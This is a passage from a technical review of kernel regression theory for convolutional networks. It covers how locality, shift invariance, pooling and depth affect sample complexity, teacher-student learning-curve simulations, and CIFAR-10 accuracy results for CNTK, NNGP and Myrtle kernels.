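The proof splits the kernel into a part with large eigenvalues and a tail of very many patterns with tiny eigenvalues, which the regression has too few examples to learn. Under the tail, each training input has a large similarity to itself, but its similarities to the other inputs are sums of many small positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. The tail's kernel matrix on the training set is therefore close to a constant times the identity matrix. A ridge adds a matrix of this form to the kernel matrix, so the tail acts as a ridge even without an explicit one.

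The size of this built-in ridge, λ_eff, is the sum of the tail's eigenvalues plus any ridge that the user adds. In high dimension, regression on n examples then recovers the fraction

nλᵢ / (nλᵢ + λ_eff)

of the target's coefficient on eigenfunction i. This is the threshold rule from the background section, with λ_eff in the role of κ, but here it is a proven statement about any given target, not an approximation averaged over training sets.

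Suppose a block of B patterns shares one eigenvalue, and the block's eigenvalues add up to as much as those of all higher-degree patterns together. With 100B examples, the regression recovers 99% of each coefficient in the block. With only B/100 examples, the block counts as part of the tail, and the regression recovers about 0.5% of each coefficient. The theorems don't cover sample sizes between these extremes, because they require n to differ from the thresholds by a factor that grows with d.

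Adding an explicit ridge only raises λ_eff, so in this regime it is best to fit the training labels exactly, even when they are noisy.

The eigenvalues in the LCN's block are not quite equal, because compact products lie inside more patches than spread-out ones. The regression learns the compact products first, and a product that only just fits in one patch can need about q times as many examples as the scaling in the table implies. The target xᵢxᵢ₊₁xᵢ₊₂ is as compact as a cubic can be.

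The theorems also require the kernel to give substantial weight to the target's degree. The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network without bias weights fails this for cubic targets, because its eigenvalues at odd degrees above one are zero. For pooled kernels, the theorems require smoothness that ReLU kernels lack, though this may be a limit of the proof. Mei and colleagues' own simulation used the NTK of a five-layer ReLU network, with d = 30. On linear, quadratic and cubic shift-invariant targets, the ordinary kernel's error fell when n was of order d, d² and d³ respectively. Averaging the kernel over shifts lowered each of these sample sizes by one power of d.

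### Locality changes the base, invariance removes a factor

The formulas in the table follow from counting the ways to place ℓ variables. For the FCN, each variable has about d possible positions, which gives about d^ℓ placements in total. For the LCN, the leftmost variable still has d possible positions, but the others must lie among the next q − 1 pixels, which leaves about q choices for each. Shift invariance merges copies of a pattern that differ only in position, so it removes the d choices for the leftmost variable but not the choices for the others.

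Invariance therefore reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about d at every degree ℓ, while locality reduces it by a factor of (d/q)^(ℓ−1), which grows with the degree. In the example, locality gives no reduction for linear targets. It gives a factor of 114 for quadratic targets, less than the 1,024 from invariance, and a factor of about 13,000 for cubic ones.

The factor is only roughly the size of the shift group because some patterns have fewer copies than there are shifts. On a ring of 32 pixels, pooling merges the 496 pairs into 16 patterns, a factor of 31 rather than 32. The difference comes from pairs of opposite pixels, which have only 16 copies because a half-turn maps each pair onto itself.

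For other groups, the number of elements can far exceed the saving in examples. Mei and colleagues consider smooth signals made of d Fourier components, which can be shifted by any real distance. There are infinitely many shifts, but they reduce the number of examples needed only by a factor of about d. The saving depends on the fraction of polynomials of the target's degree that are invariant under the group.

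Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, computed this fraction for any group of permutations of the input variables. They kept d fixed and let n grow, so that the regression reaches higher degrees. As the degree rises, the invariant fraction of the spherical harmonics tends to one over the size of the group, so the saving tends to the size of the group, at a rate that depends on the group. Six variables have 720 permutations, but the saving at degree one is only a factor of six, because the only invariant linear function, up to scaling, is the sum of the variables. Shifts of a long row reach their full saving quickly, because every shift except the identity moves all the variables. Shifts within small separate blocks take longer, because many of them leave most variables in place. In simulations with 12 variables,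 the improvement came later with blocks of two than with blocks of six.

*The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2023) extends the fixed-dimension result to smooth groups acting on curved spaces. A finite group again multiplies the effective number of examples by its size, while a continuous group lowers the dimension of the problem. For example, a function on an ordinary sphere that is invariant to rotation about the polar axis depends only on latitude, one variable instead of two.

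These rates are optimal, and they show that multiplying the effective number of examples by a constant can help very little when the target is rough. If we know only that the target is invariant and Lipschitz (its slope is bounded), the bound of Bietti and colleagues on the squared error falls as n^(−2/(d+1)). With d = 1,024, multiplying the effective number of examples by 1,024 lowers this bound by 1.3%. Locality changes the exponent. In the corresponding bound that Misiakiewicz and Mei give for the LCN, the exponent depends only on the patch and is of order 1/q.

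### Invariance has to enter the fit

Training an ordinary FCN kernel and averaging its output over all shifts of the test image also gives an invariant prediction and takes less computation, but Mei and colleagues proved that this averaging barely helps. With n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the FCN kernel learns the part of the target of degree up to ℓ and nothing of higher degree. If the target is invariant, that part is too, so averaging doesn't change it, and averaging can't recover the higher-degree part. The shift-averaged kernel, trained on the same examples, also learns the part of degree ℓ + 1. Training the FCN kernel on all shifted copies of the examples does equally well, because pooling is equivalent to data augmentation.

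Mei and colleagues also measured the saving on MNIST digits, each moved by a random wrap-around shift. They compared the NTK of a two-layer FCN with its average over all 784 shifts and measured the gap between their learning curves. They expected the saving to follow an effective dimension smaller than the number of pixels, because most of the variation in photographs and scans lies in a few smooth components. To vary that dimension, they kept only the strongest T Fourier components of the images, with T from 20 to 784. The saving grew roughly in proportion to T at first and then levelled off. The factor of d in the table therefore probably overstates what invariance saves on real images.

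### What the savings cost

A kernel needs fewer examples when its functions form a smaller space, but it cannot learn a function outside that space from any number of examples. The LCN kernel cannot learn the product of two pixels that share no patch, and the pooled CNN kernel cannot learn labels that depend on position. With d = 1,024 and q = 9, the space has 2^1,024 dimensions for the FCN kernel, 262,145 for the LCN kernel and 257 for the pooled CNN kernel.

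Suppose a cubic target has 90% of its power in local, shift-invariant patterns, 8% in local patterns that depend on position, and 2% in products of distant pixels. The pooled CNN reduces the error to about 10% of the target's power within a few thousand examples, then stops improving. The LCN overtakes it somewhere beyond the 83,000 examples in the table and stops improving at 2%. The FCN can eliminate the error, but it needs on the order of a billion examples. The best kernel depends on the number of examples, and the more restrictive kernels do better when data is scarce.

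Misiakiewicz and Mei simulated an extreme case, again with d = 30, in which the products xᵢxᵢ₊₁xᵢ₊₂ alternate in sign along the row. The LCN and FCN kernels learnt this target exactly as fast as the version without alternating signs, since neither kernel favours targets that treat every position alike. The two kernels with global pooling did as badly as predicting zero, or worse.

### Partial pooling and downsampling

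Pooling over windows of ω positions lies between these extremes. To describe it, take the d copies of one pattern along the row and combine them in waves. The smoothest wave gives every copy the same coefficient, which is the shift-invariant sum. In other waves the coefficient rises and falls j times along the row. These waves are the eigenfunctions of the locally pooled kernel, and pooling multiplies the LCN's eigenvalue for wave j by

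κⱼ = 1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/ω) cos(2πjk/d), with k running from 1 to ω − 1.

The average of κⱼ over all d waves is one, so pooling moves weight from high-frequency waves to low-frequency ones without changing the total. For d = 1,024 and windows of 32 pixels, the invariant sum gets a factor of 32, a wave with a period of 128 pixels gets 26, and one with a period of 64 pixels gets 13. At a period of 32 pixels the factor is zero, because each window covers exactly one period and the coefficients cancel.

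A factor of zero means the kernel can't represent the wave. This happens only when some period fits a whole number of times into both the window and the row. If ω and d have no common divisor greater than 1, the locally pooled kernel can represent every function the LCN kernel can, and local pooling only changes how many examples it takes to learn each one. In the simulation with d = 30 and windows of five, the factor is 5 for the invariant target and 0.2 for the one with alternating signs. The kernel learned the alternating target more slowly, as these factors imply.

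For smooth targets the scaling becomes d·q^(ℓ−1)/ω, which gives 2,592 examples for the case in the table with windows of 32 pixels. Misiakiewicz and Mei proved this only for a simplified kernel, which cuts the row into separate segments of ω pixels and pools within each. The existing proof relies on the order of learning following the degree. This no longer holds with overlapping windows, because a smooth combination of cubic patterns can have a larger eigenvalue than a jagged combination of quadratic ones. They expect the simplified kernel to behave like the one with overlapping windows.

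CNNs often follow pooling with downsampling, which keeps only one in every Δ of the pooled outputs. In a one-layer kernel, this reduces computation but not the number of examples needed. When Δ equals the pooling window size ω, the eigenvalue of the shift-invariant patterns is exactly the same with and without downsampling. For other steps up to ω, numerical checks showed little change in the smooth waves. Kernel regression with windows of ten pixels gave almost the same error on an invariant cubic for Δ = 1, 3, 6 and 10. A step larger than ω skips some patches' outputs and makes some patterns unlearnable, still without reducing the number of examples needed. Downsampling may still help deeper networks, where it widens the region that the next layer covers.

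### Small deformations

Exact shift invariance is a strong assumption, since real images do not wrap around at the edges. Bietti and colleagues replace it with a weaker one, in which the target only has to be smooth under a chosen set of rearrangements of the pixels, such as shifts by a few positions. They express this by requiring the target to be a weighted average, over the set, of some other function. The matching kernel averages in the same way:

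K(x, x′) = Σ_σ h(σ) κ(σx·x′),

where σ runs over the rearrangements, the weights h(σ) add up to one, and κ is the function that defines the FCN kernel. Local pooling with full-size filters has this form. It averages over shifts of up to ω − 1 pixels, with weights that fall linearly with distance.

With enough examples, averaging over a window of ω pixels is guaranteed to reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of ω^(1/α), where the FCN kernel's k-th eigenvalue falls as k^(-α). Misiakiewicz and Mei obtain the same factor for kernels with small patches, using the patch kernel's α. Since α is greater than one, the factor is smaller than the ω one might expect. When averaging covers a whole group, it either keeps a pattern unchanged or deletes it, so it is enough to count the patterns that remain. Averaging over part of a group shrinks patterns by varying amounts, and the proof controls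 only the total shrinkage. A finer analysis could close the gap, which is small for kernels whose eigenvalues fall slowly.

The same argument covers irregular deformations. Bietti and colleagues define a set of rearrangements in which the displacement between any two pixels changes by at most twice their distance. This set has more than 1.7^d members, so for d = 1,024 there are over 10²³⁵ rearrangements, compared with 1,024 shifts. The asymptotic saving is exponential in d. This is encouraging for images, where small distortions rarely change the label. But these rearrangements are more like local shuffles than the stretching of a real object, and savings this large appear only at astronomically large sample sizes. For rough targets, the exponent of the learning curve still suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

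### What a second layer adds

A second convolutional layer can represent some of the interactions that a one-layer local kernel cannot. Bietti (2021), in *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models*, found that a low-degree polynomial can replace the second layer's kernel function with no loss of performance. Misiakiewicz and Mei use this to sketch the simplest case, in which the second layer squares the similarity it receives. The first layer supplies all products of pixels within a patch. Squaring a sum produces cross terms, so the second layer adds products of two such pixel products from different patches, provided that both patches lie within its window.

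With first-layer patches and second-layer windows of nine positions each and no pooling, the one-layer kernel contains pairs of pixels up to eight positions apart, or 8,192 pairs in a row of 1,024 pixels. The two-layer kernel contains pairs up to 16 positions apart, or 16,384 pairs, while the FCN kernel contains all 523,776. The second layer matters more at higher degrees because it can join a triple in one patch to a triple in another. By Misiakiewicz and Mei's bound, the functions of the two-layer kernel span at most 2.4 billion dimensions, nearly ten thousand times as many as those of the one-layer kernel. This number still grows only in proportion to d.

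The two-layer kernel spreads its weight over more patterns, so it needs more examples than the one-layer kernel when the target is a sum of one-patch functions. Pooling after the first layer makes an interaction less sensitive to the exact distance between the two patches, and pooling after the second makes it less sensitive to where the pair lies in the image. A classifier might well need both, since the distance between an animal's ear and eye varies a little and their position in the picture varies a lot.

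This account of two layers is a sketch, and Misiakiewicz and Mei leave the sample-size theorem for overlapping patches to future work. The theorem in *Eigenspace Restructuring* covers many layers, but only with patches that do not overlap. Favero finds that infinitely wide deep CNNs can escape the curse of dimensionality on local targets by adapting to the spatial scale on which the target varies. In a one-layer kernel, the choice of q fixes the scale in advance.

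## Simulations with known targets: locality, shift invariance and learning curves

A convolutional kernel may do well on photographs because the labels depend on small groups of neighbouring pixels, because the labels stay the same when the image shifts, or both. Local filters exploit the first property, and weight sharing with pooling exploits the second. Experiments on photographs cannot easily separate the two. Nobody can write down the function that gives the right labels, so nobody can change one of its properties and keep the other.

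In a teacher–student experiment, the experimenter chooses a function, the teacher, and uses it to label n random inputs. The experimenter then fits a kernel, the student, to those labels and measures its error on new inputs.

Favero and colleagues use a teacher that is a sum of random functions, one for each patch of t neighbouring variables. A local teacher has a different function at each position, while a convolutional teacher has the same function at every position. The students are the kernels of one-layer LCNs and pooled CNNs with patches of size q, which can be larger or smaller than t. Either student can be trained on either teacher.

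The random functions come from a Gaussian process with an exponent α that sets how rough they are. At α = 1, the functions are continuous but have no derivative, and the average squared difference between their values at two nearby patches is proportional to the distance between the patches. Functions with α above 2 have a first derivative. The Laplace kernel and the NTK of a ReLU network both generate functions with α = 1, while the NNGP kernel of a ReLU network generates functions with α = 3.

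### The predicted exponent

Favero and colleagues predict that the error falls as n^(−β) with

**β = α/q**, provided that q is at least t.

The formula contains neither the input dimension d nor the teacher's patch size. It is also the same for both students when the teacher is convolutional.

The argument relies on the rule that n examples are enough to learn roughly n eigenfunctions. Suppose each variable runs around a circle, the inputs are spread evenly, and the patch kernel depends only on the difference between two patches. The patch kernel's eigenfunctions are then waves. Each wave has q frequencies, one per variable in the patch, and its eigenvalue depends only on the overall frequency k, the length of the vector of those q frequencies. The eigenvalue falls as k rises, so regression learns the waves in order of increasing k.

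The number of waves with overall frequency below k grows as k^q, like the volume of a ball in q dimensions. A pooled CNN has one eigenfunction per wave, so n examples cover the waves up to about k = n^(1/q). The error is the teacher's power in the waves beyond that point. The teacher's waves involve only t variables, so about k^(t−1) of them lie near frequency k, each with power of about k^(−(α+t)). Summing their power from k onwards gives about k^(−α), which does not depend on t. Substituting k = n^(1/q) gives an error of about n^(−α/q).

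The student's patch size remains in the formula because the kernel has similar eigenvalues for all waves of the same overall frequency, however few variables they involve. If each frequency can only be −1, 0 or 1, a patch of nine variables has 19,683 waves, and only 27 of them involve no variable beyond the first three. A student with q = 9 must learn low-frequency waves across all nine variables to learn the few that make up a teacher with t = 3. Overlapping patches raise the eigenvalues of the more compact waves, but by a factor of at most q, which leaves the exponent unchanged.

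For α = 1, halving the error takes 2^q times as many examples, which is 8 times as many at q = 3 and 512 times as many at q = 9. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a thousand times as many at q = 3 and a billion times as many at q = 9.

### What weight sharing saves

An LCN has m copies of each wave, one per patch, so n examples are only enough to learn waves up to a frequency of about (n/m)^(1/q). It therefore needs m times as many examples as the pooled CNN to reach the same error, but its error falls with the same exponent. Weight sharing with pooling reduces the number of examples needed by a fixed factor, whereas smaller patches reduce it by a factor that grows as the required error falls.

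Favero and colleagues conclude that locality, more than weight sharing, explains the performance of convolutional architectures. In his 2025 thesis, Favero describes the gain from invariance as real but generally too small to overcome the curse of dimensionality. Invariance does leave the exponent β unchanged, but the fixed factor it contributes can be large in practice. A 32 × 32 image with a patch at every pixel has m = 1,024, and having 1,024 times as many effective examples lowers the error tenfold at β = 1/3 and roughly halves it at β = 1/9.

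Invariance matters more in the theorems on polynomial targets, where it saved more examples than locality did for quadratic targets in 1,024 variables. Those theorems let d grow with n. Favero and colleagues hold d fixed and let n grow without limit, so a difference in exponents eventually matters more than any fixed factor. For a training set of realistic size, both effects can matter.

### What is proved and what is heuristic

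Favero and colleagues prove that the teacher's power beyond the student's first n eigenfunctions falls as n^(−α/q), for evenly spread inputs on the torus described above. Going from that power to the test error is heuristic, because this step relies on the replica method and has rigorous support only in special cases.

The formula also requires that the teacher not be too smooth for the student. For a student with the ReLU NTK and q = 3, this means α ≤ 8, which holds for all the teachers in these experiments.

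A second theorem covers regression with a ridge that shrinks as n^(−γ), where γ lies between 0 and 1/2. If the student's smoothness exponent is αₛ, the error falls with exponent γα/(αₛ + q). The proof avoids the replica method but treats the eigenfunctions as Gaussian random variables. The actual eigenfunctions are waves, which are not Gaussian, and Favero and colleagues assume that the result still holds for them.

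The theorem confirms that the exponent does not depend on d, but it does not confirm the value α/q. With α = αₛ = 1 and q = 3, it gives an exponent below 1/8, compared with 1/3 without a ridge. The theorem covers only ridges larger than about n^(−1/2), which are too large to reach the faster rate. Regression learns only the eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues exceed the ridge, and the n-th eigenvalue in this case is much smaller, about n^(−4/3).

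### The simulations

For the simulations, Favero and colleagues gave both teacher and student the Laplace kernel on patches, so that α = 1, with a patch at every position. They drew inputs evenly from a cube with d = 9 unless stated otherwise, trained on 128 to 8,192 examples, tested on 8,192 more, and averaged over 128 random teachers. The results for convolutional teachers were as follows:

- **Input dimension.** With t = q = 3, the error fell as n^(−1/3) for d = 9, 12 and 15.
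- **Student patch size.** With t = 3 and q = 3, 5, 7 and 9, the exponent was 1/q. At q = 9 the patch covers the whole input, and the curse of dimensionality returned for both students, pooled or not.
- **Patches that are too small.** When q was below t, the error stopped falling, because the student could not represent the teacher.
- **Weight sharing.** The learning curves of the two students had the same slope. Dividing the LCN's number of examples by the number of patches placed its curve on top of the pooled CNN's.

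Local teachers gave the LCN the same exponents. The pooled CNN, being shift-invariant, made no progress on a local teacher as n grew.

These experiments test the exponents only from 128 to 8,192 examples. Over that range, the error should fall by a factor of 4 at β = 1/3, by 1.8 at β = 1/7 and by 1.6 at β = 1/9. The difference between small patches and full-size ones is therefore easy to see, but the difference between q = 7 and q = 9 is not. The inputs also had at most 15 variables, so independence from d at the scale of images is still an extrapolation.

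The prediction still fit well when the simulations departed from its assumptions. The theorem places inputs on a torus, but the simulations drew them from a cube, which has edges. In their supplement, Favero and colleagues also drew inputs from a sphere. The exponent was still 1/q for small patches but became 1/(d − 1) for full-size ones, because a sphere has one dimension fewer than the space around it. They found the same exponents when they replaced the Laplace kernel with the exact NTK of a one-layer ReLU CNN, which does not depend only on the difference between patches. Kernels computed from randomly initialised CNNs with about a million channels gave similar results.

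### A check on CIFAR-10

The supplement also contains a test on photographs. Each task used two classes from CIFAR-10, labelled +1 and −1, and the students were LCN kernels with filters 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide. A filter 32 pixels wide covers the whole image. The fitted exponents were:

| Filter width | Airplane or car | Cat or dog |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

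Smaller filters gave faster learning on both tasks, as the theory predicts. (Favero and colleagues write at one point that the exponent increases with filter size, but their fitted exponents decrease.) For cats and dogs, halving the error would take about 550 times as many examples with the smallest filters and about 20,000 times as many with the largest. For airplanes and cars, the figures are 38 and 59. The fits cover only the last tenfold increase in n.

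The measured exponents do not match the theory. For a target with α = 1 and inputs that fill all 3,072 dimensions of a colour image, the theory predicts an exponent of about 0.0003 for full-size filters, not 0.17 or 0.07. Photographs occupy a small part of that space, and the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks much faster as n grows than it would for points that fill the space. Favero and colleagues suggest that a lower effective dimension governs the learning curve, and that this dimension can change with patch size. The experiment therefore supports the predicted ordering of the filter sizes but not the formula for the exponent.

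### Deep kernels adapt to the scale of the target

A one-layer kernel learns efficiently only if its designer chooses the right patch size. *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart, 2023) shows that a deep convolutional kernel adapts to the target's scale without the designer having to guess it.

Their networks have ReLU units, non-overlapping patches and a flattened readout. Each first-layer patch is scaled to length one. In the simplest case, a patch has two variables, so it is a point on a circle and one angle describes it. A network with three hidden layers and filters of size two at each layer then takes eight variables, or four angles. A unit in the first layer depends on one angle, a unit in the second on two neighbouring angles, and a unit in the third on all four.

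The kernel's eigenfunctions fall into groups, one for each hidden layer. Each eigenfunction belongs to the layer with the smallest receptive field that contains all its variables. If that receptive field has e angles and the function varies with all of them at overall frequency k, its NTK eigenvalue falls as k^(−(1+e)). For the NNGP kernel the exponent is −(3+e). An FCN on the same inputs has only one group, and every eigenvalue falls as k^(−(1+D)), where D is the total number of angles.

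As in an FCN, the exponents come from points where the kernel is not smooth. Each ReLU layer adds a cusp to the kernel where two inputs agree on the entire receptive field of one of the layer's units. A cusp in e angles contributes eigenvalues that fall as k^(−(1+e)).

For a function of two distant patches, the theorem gives the exponent of the whole region, which cannot be right when the region is large. Because the second layer's ReLU multiplies first-layer similarities, a product of two waves of frequency k, one on each patch, has an eigenvalue of at least order k^(−6). But for a region with 16 angles, the theorem gives k^(−17). The lower bound of Geifman and colleagues also rules out such fast decay. This error does not affect the learning curves, because functions that ignore most of the patches make up a vanishing fraction of the eigenfunctions.

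### How much adaptation is worth

The spectrum leads to a learning curve by the same reasoning as with one layer. Counting all the waves on D angles, the n-th largest eigenvalue is about n^(−(1+D)/D). If the target depends on a region of e angles, the regression learns its waves up to the frequency at which k^(−(1+e)) equals that eigenvalue. The target's power beyond that frequency is again k^(−α), which gives

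β = α(1 + D) / (D(1 + e)).

In the four-angle case with 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the deep CNN's kernel learns waves on a single angle up to a frequency of about 316, and the FCN's kernel up to about 10. The table shows how many times more examples each kernel needs to halve the error when α = 1. The matched kernel belongs to a convolutional network whose last hidden units cover exactly the region the target depends on.

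| Target depends on | Matched kernel | Deep CNN | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One angle | 2 | 3.0 | 16 |
| Two neighbouring angles under one second-layer unit | 4 | 5.3 | 16 |
| All four angles | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The deep CNN learns somewhat more slowly than the two smaller kernels matched to the target's patch size, but it can represent functions of the whole input, which they cannot. As the input grows, the deep CNN's exponent tends to α/(1 + e), while the FCN's tends to zero. Even for very large inputs, halving the deep CNN's error therefore takes 4 times as many examples for a one-angle target and 8 times as many for a two-angle target.

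This formula is heuristic in the same way as the one-layer result. For regression with the best ridge at each n, Cagnetta and colleagues prove a corresponding bound using standard theory. If the target depends on one angle and its first derivative has a finite average square, the guaranteed exponent tends to 1/2 as the number of angles grows. For the FCN it is 2/(2 + D), which is 0.004 at D = 512. The guarantee also covers noisy labels and targets that are sums of functions, each depending on a separate small region. In a simulation with added noise, the error fell at the guaranteed rate. Without noise or a ridge, it fell faster, as the heuristic formula predicts.

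Cagnetta and colleagues tested the heuristic formula with NTKs as both teacher and student, using up to 8,192 examples and 16 random teachers per curve. A student with three hidden layers learned targets that depended on one or two angles at the predicted rates, and its rate slowed to n^(−1/4) on targets that depended on all four. Agreement was similar for patches of three variables and for inputs drawn from a cube or a Gaussian distribution. Overlapping patches did not change the exponents, although the proof excludes them.

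On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes such as airplanes and cars or cats and birds, the deep convolutional kernels did best, and the shallow convolutional and fully connected kernels did worst. The targets here are unknown, so this result is consistent with the theory but does not directly test the adaptation.

Cagnetta and colleagues removed pooling and overlap from LeNet, a small early CNN, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% to 53%. They consider the two accuracies close enough to justify leaving out both features.

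### Targets drawn from a deep CNN

A common explanation for the success of deep CNNs is that images are hierarchical, with objects made of parts and parts made of edges, and that stacked convolutional layers have the same structure. If so, a deep CNN should easily learn functions that another deep CNN generates. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this idea using an infinitely wide deep CNN with random weights as the teacher and a student with the same architecture.

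No method, including any trained network, can achieve an error that falls faster than n^(−3/D) on such a target. The outputs of the random network form a Gaussian process, so the best possible predictor is Bayesian inference with that process's covariance. This is the same as ridgeless regression with the NNGP kernel, so no other method can have a better exponent.

Cagnetta and colleagues take the value 3/D from the heuristic formula, with α = 3 and e = D. But when teacher and student have the same kernel, as they do here, the target's power beyond the first n eigenfunctions is a proven lower bound on the error, so the negative conclusion does not depend on the replica method.

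A 32 × 32 greyscale image cut into pairs of pixels has D = 512, which gives an exponent of 0.006. Halving the error would take about 10⁵¹ times as many examples. An unstructured function of the whole image with the same smoothness has the same exponent, so the teacher's hierarchical structure does not make its outputs easier to learn. Favero and colleagues quote exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 for trained CNNs on ImageNet, where halving the error takes 4 to 10 times as many examples. A random deep CNN could produce an exponent of 0.3 only on inputs with an effective dimension of about 10.

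These targets are hard because the wiring restricts the function very little. A second-layer unit receives input from only a small region, but an infinitely wide layer has infinitely many units for each region. Together they pass on all the details of that region, and the top layer can combine these details in any way. Smoothness is the only limit on the resulting function.

The kernel theory supports a narrower claim about depth than the common explanation does. Depth helps when the target is a sum of functions of small regions whose size the designer does not know. It does not help an infinitely wide CNN learn a general function that combines the whole image, even if that function has the same layered structure as the network.

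A stricter form of hierarchy passes only a summary up the tree. An example with four patches is

f(x) = g(h₁(x⁽¹⁾, x⁽²⁾), h₂(x⁽³⁾, x⁽⁴⁾)),

where h₁ and h₂ each return a single number. Cagnetta and colleagues cite statistical proofs that far fewer examples contain enough information to learn functions of this kind. Those proofs do not provide a practical algorithm that does so. In preliminary experiments that they mention but do not show, deep convolutional kernels did not learn such functions efficiently when g, h₁ and h₂ were random.

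Favero likewise concludes in his thesis that deep CNNs in the kernel regime cannot efficiently learn data with long-range nonlinear dependencies, and that explaining the benefits of hierarchy requires networks that learn features. He also warns that gradient descent may not find a hierarchical function even when a deep network can represent it compactly.

Favero and his co-authors later replaced random functions with a random grammar, which expands each class label into symbols, and each symbol into smaller ones, down to the input. He reports that deep networks that learn features can classify such data with a number of examples that grows only polynomially with d.

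## Kernel regression on real images

For photographs, the theory predicts how kernels rank in accuracy, but not how many images each one needs. If labels depend mainly on small groups of nearby pixels and rarely change when the picture shifts, the kernel of a pooled CNN should be the most accurate on training sets of realistic size, followed by the kernel of a flattened CNN and then that of an FCN. Kernel regression on CIFAR-10 confirms this ranking, but the size of the gaps depends heavily on image preprocessing.

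### The first exact results

In 2019, Arora and colleagues ran the first large test with exact kernels, computing CNTKs for CIFAR-10. They used all 50,000 training images without augmentation (adding altered copies), then repeated the experiment with 2,000. The depth ranged from 3 to 21 layers, counting the readout. Each layer of 3 × 3 filters widens the region that a unit depends on by two pixels, so this region grows with depth. The table gives the percentage of test images that each kernel classified correctly.

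| Layers | Region per unit | Flattened, 50,000 images | Pooled, 50,000 images | Flattened, 2,000 images | Pooled, 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 × 5 | 64.5 | 70.5 | 40.9 | 49.7 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 65.5 | 75.9 | 42.5 | 51.1 |
| 6 | 11 × 11 | 66.0 | 76.7 | 43.4 | 51.7 |
| 11 | 21 × 21 | 65.9 | 77.4 | 43.4 | 51.9 |
| 21 | whole image | 64.1 | 77.1 | 42.5 | 52.2 |

The closest comparison with a fully connected kernel comes from the NNGP results of Novak and colleagues, which are 58.9% for the FCN and 67.1% for the flattened CNN. Locality therefore adds about eight points in these experiments, and pooling about eleven.

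The three-layer flattened kernel is a good test of locality because its predictions are sums of functions that each depend on one 5 × 5 window, so it cannot represent interactions between distant parts of an image. An FCN's kernel can represent all such interactions, yet it scores more than five points lower. Either distant interactions matter little for these labels, or 50,000 images are too few to learn them. Enlarging the windows to 11 × 11 adds only 1.5 points.

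The architectures ranked in nearly the same order with 2,000 images as with 50,000. Arora and colleagues suggest screening candidate architectures with small kernel matrices, since a matrix for 2,000 images has 625 times fewer entries than one for 50,000.

### What raised the accuracy

Later in 2019, Li, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy to 88.9% in several steps. The table shows these steps for their NNGP kernel with eight convolutional layers.

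| Kernel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No pooling | 65.5% |
| Global average pooling | 77.9% |
| Local pooling, shifts of up to 12 pixels | 80.6% |
| The same, with mirror images added to the training set | 82.1% |
| The same, with patch filters applied first | 88.9% |

Pooling has the same effect as training on shifted copies, so the first four rows concern symmetries of the labels. For the last step, Li, Wang and colleagues instead cut 2,048 random 5 × 5 patches from the training images, normalised and whitened them, and used them as the filters of a fixed first layer. (Whitening rescales the data so that all its principal components have about the same variance.) The kernel then compared this layer's outputs instead of the raw pixels. An older method that used such patches without a neural kernel had reached 85.6%, with 256,000 patches and mirror images.

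The patches come from the training data, so the final kernel depends on the architecture and the images, but not on the labels. The theory in the preceding sections does not cover this step, which added almost seven points.

The gain from pooling also depends on the dataset. The best amount of pooling raised the five-layer CNTK's accuracy by 1.5 points on Fashion-MNIST, from 92.3% to 93.8%, compared with 13.6 points on CIFAR-10.

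Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020) did slightly better with a simpler kernel in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*. They used the NNGP kernels of CNNs that pool at several stages instead of only at the end. Each pooling step halves the width and height of both images. They also tried replacing the ReLU function κ₁ with a Gaussian function that behaves similarly. These kernels are called Myrtle kernels, after the networks that inspired them.

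On whitened images, the Myrtle kernels with 5, 7 and 10 layers reached accuracies of 85.8%, 86.6% and 87.5%. Replacing the ReLU function with the Gaussian one raised the 10-layer kernel's accuracy to 88.2%, and adding mirror images raised it to 89.8%. An ordinary Gaussian kernel, which does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, reached 57.4%.

Whitening accounts for much of this progress. Without it, the five-layer kernel's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 77.7%, close to the 77.4% that Arora and colleagues had reached with global pooling. Shankar and colleagues conclude that their kernels give dramatically better results than NTKs, but the comparison is not fair because the CNTK results come from images that were not whitened.

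Other evidence suggests that the NNGP kernel is at least as good as the NTK on photographs. With local pooling and mirror images, the best NNGP kernel of Li, Wang and colleagues reached 82.2% accuracy and their best CNTK 81.4%. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues also found in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that NNGP kernels often outperform NTKs.

### Up to five million images

Computing a CIFAR-10 kernel matrix on one graphics processor takes less than a minute for a plain Gaussian kernel and about 300 hours for the ten-layer Myrtle kernel. Regression then requires solving a linear system with one unknown per training image for each class. For these reasons, most studies stopped at 50,000 or 100,000 images. Adlam, Lee and colleagues split both tasks across many machines and reached five million images in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*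 (2023). Their largest kernel matrix takes up about 100 terabytes.

They enlarged the training set in two ways. First, they augmented CIFAR-10 by a factor of 20, to a million images, with small shifts, mirror images and changes of colour and contrast. Second, they used CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

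| Kernel | Augmented CIFAR-10 (1 million) | CIFAR-5m |
|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64.1% | 69.9% (2 million images) |
| CNN, flattened | 81.3% | 83.4% (5 million) |
| CNN, pooled (Myrtle) | 91.2% | 89.1% (1.6 million) |

In 2023, 91.2% was the highest published accuracy for a pure kernel method on CIFAR-10. The first column gives the fairest comparison of the three kinds of kernel, since all three had the same augmentation. In that column, the flattened CNN is 17 points more accurate than the FCN, about twice the gap without augmentation. The gap may be wider partly because the augmented data includes small shifts, which give the flattened kernel some of the benefit of pooling.

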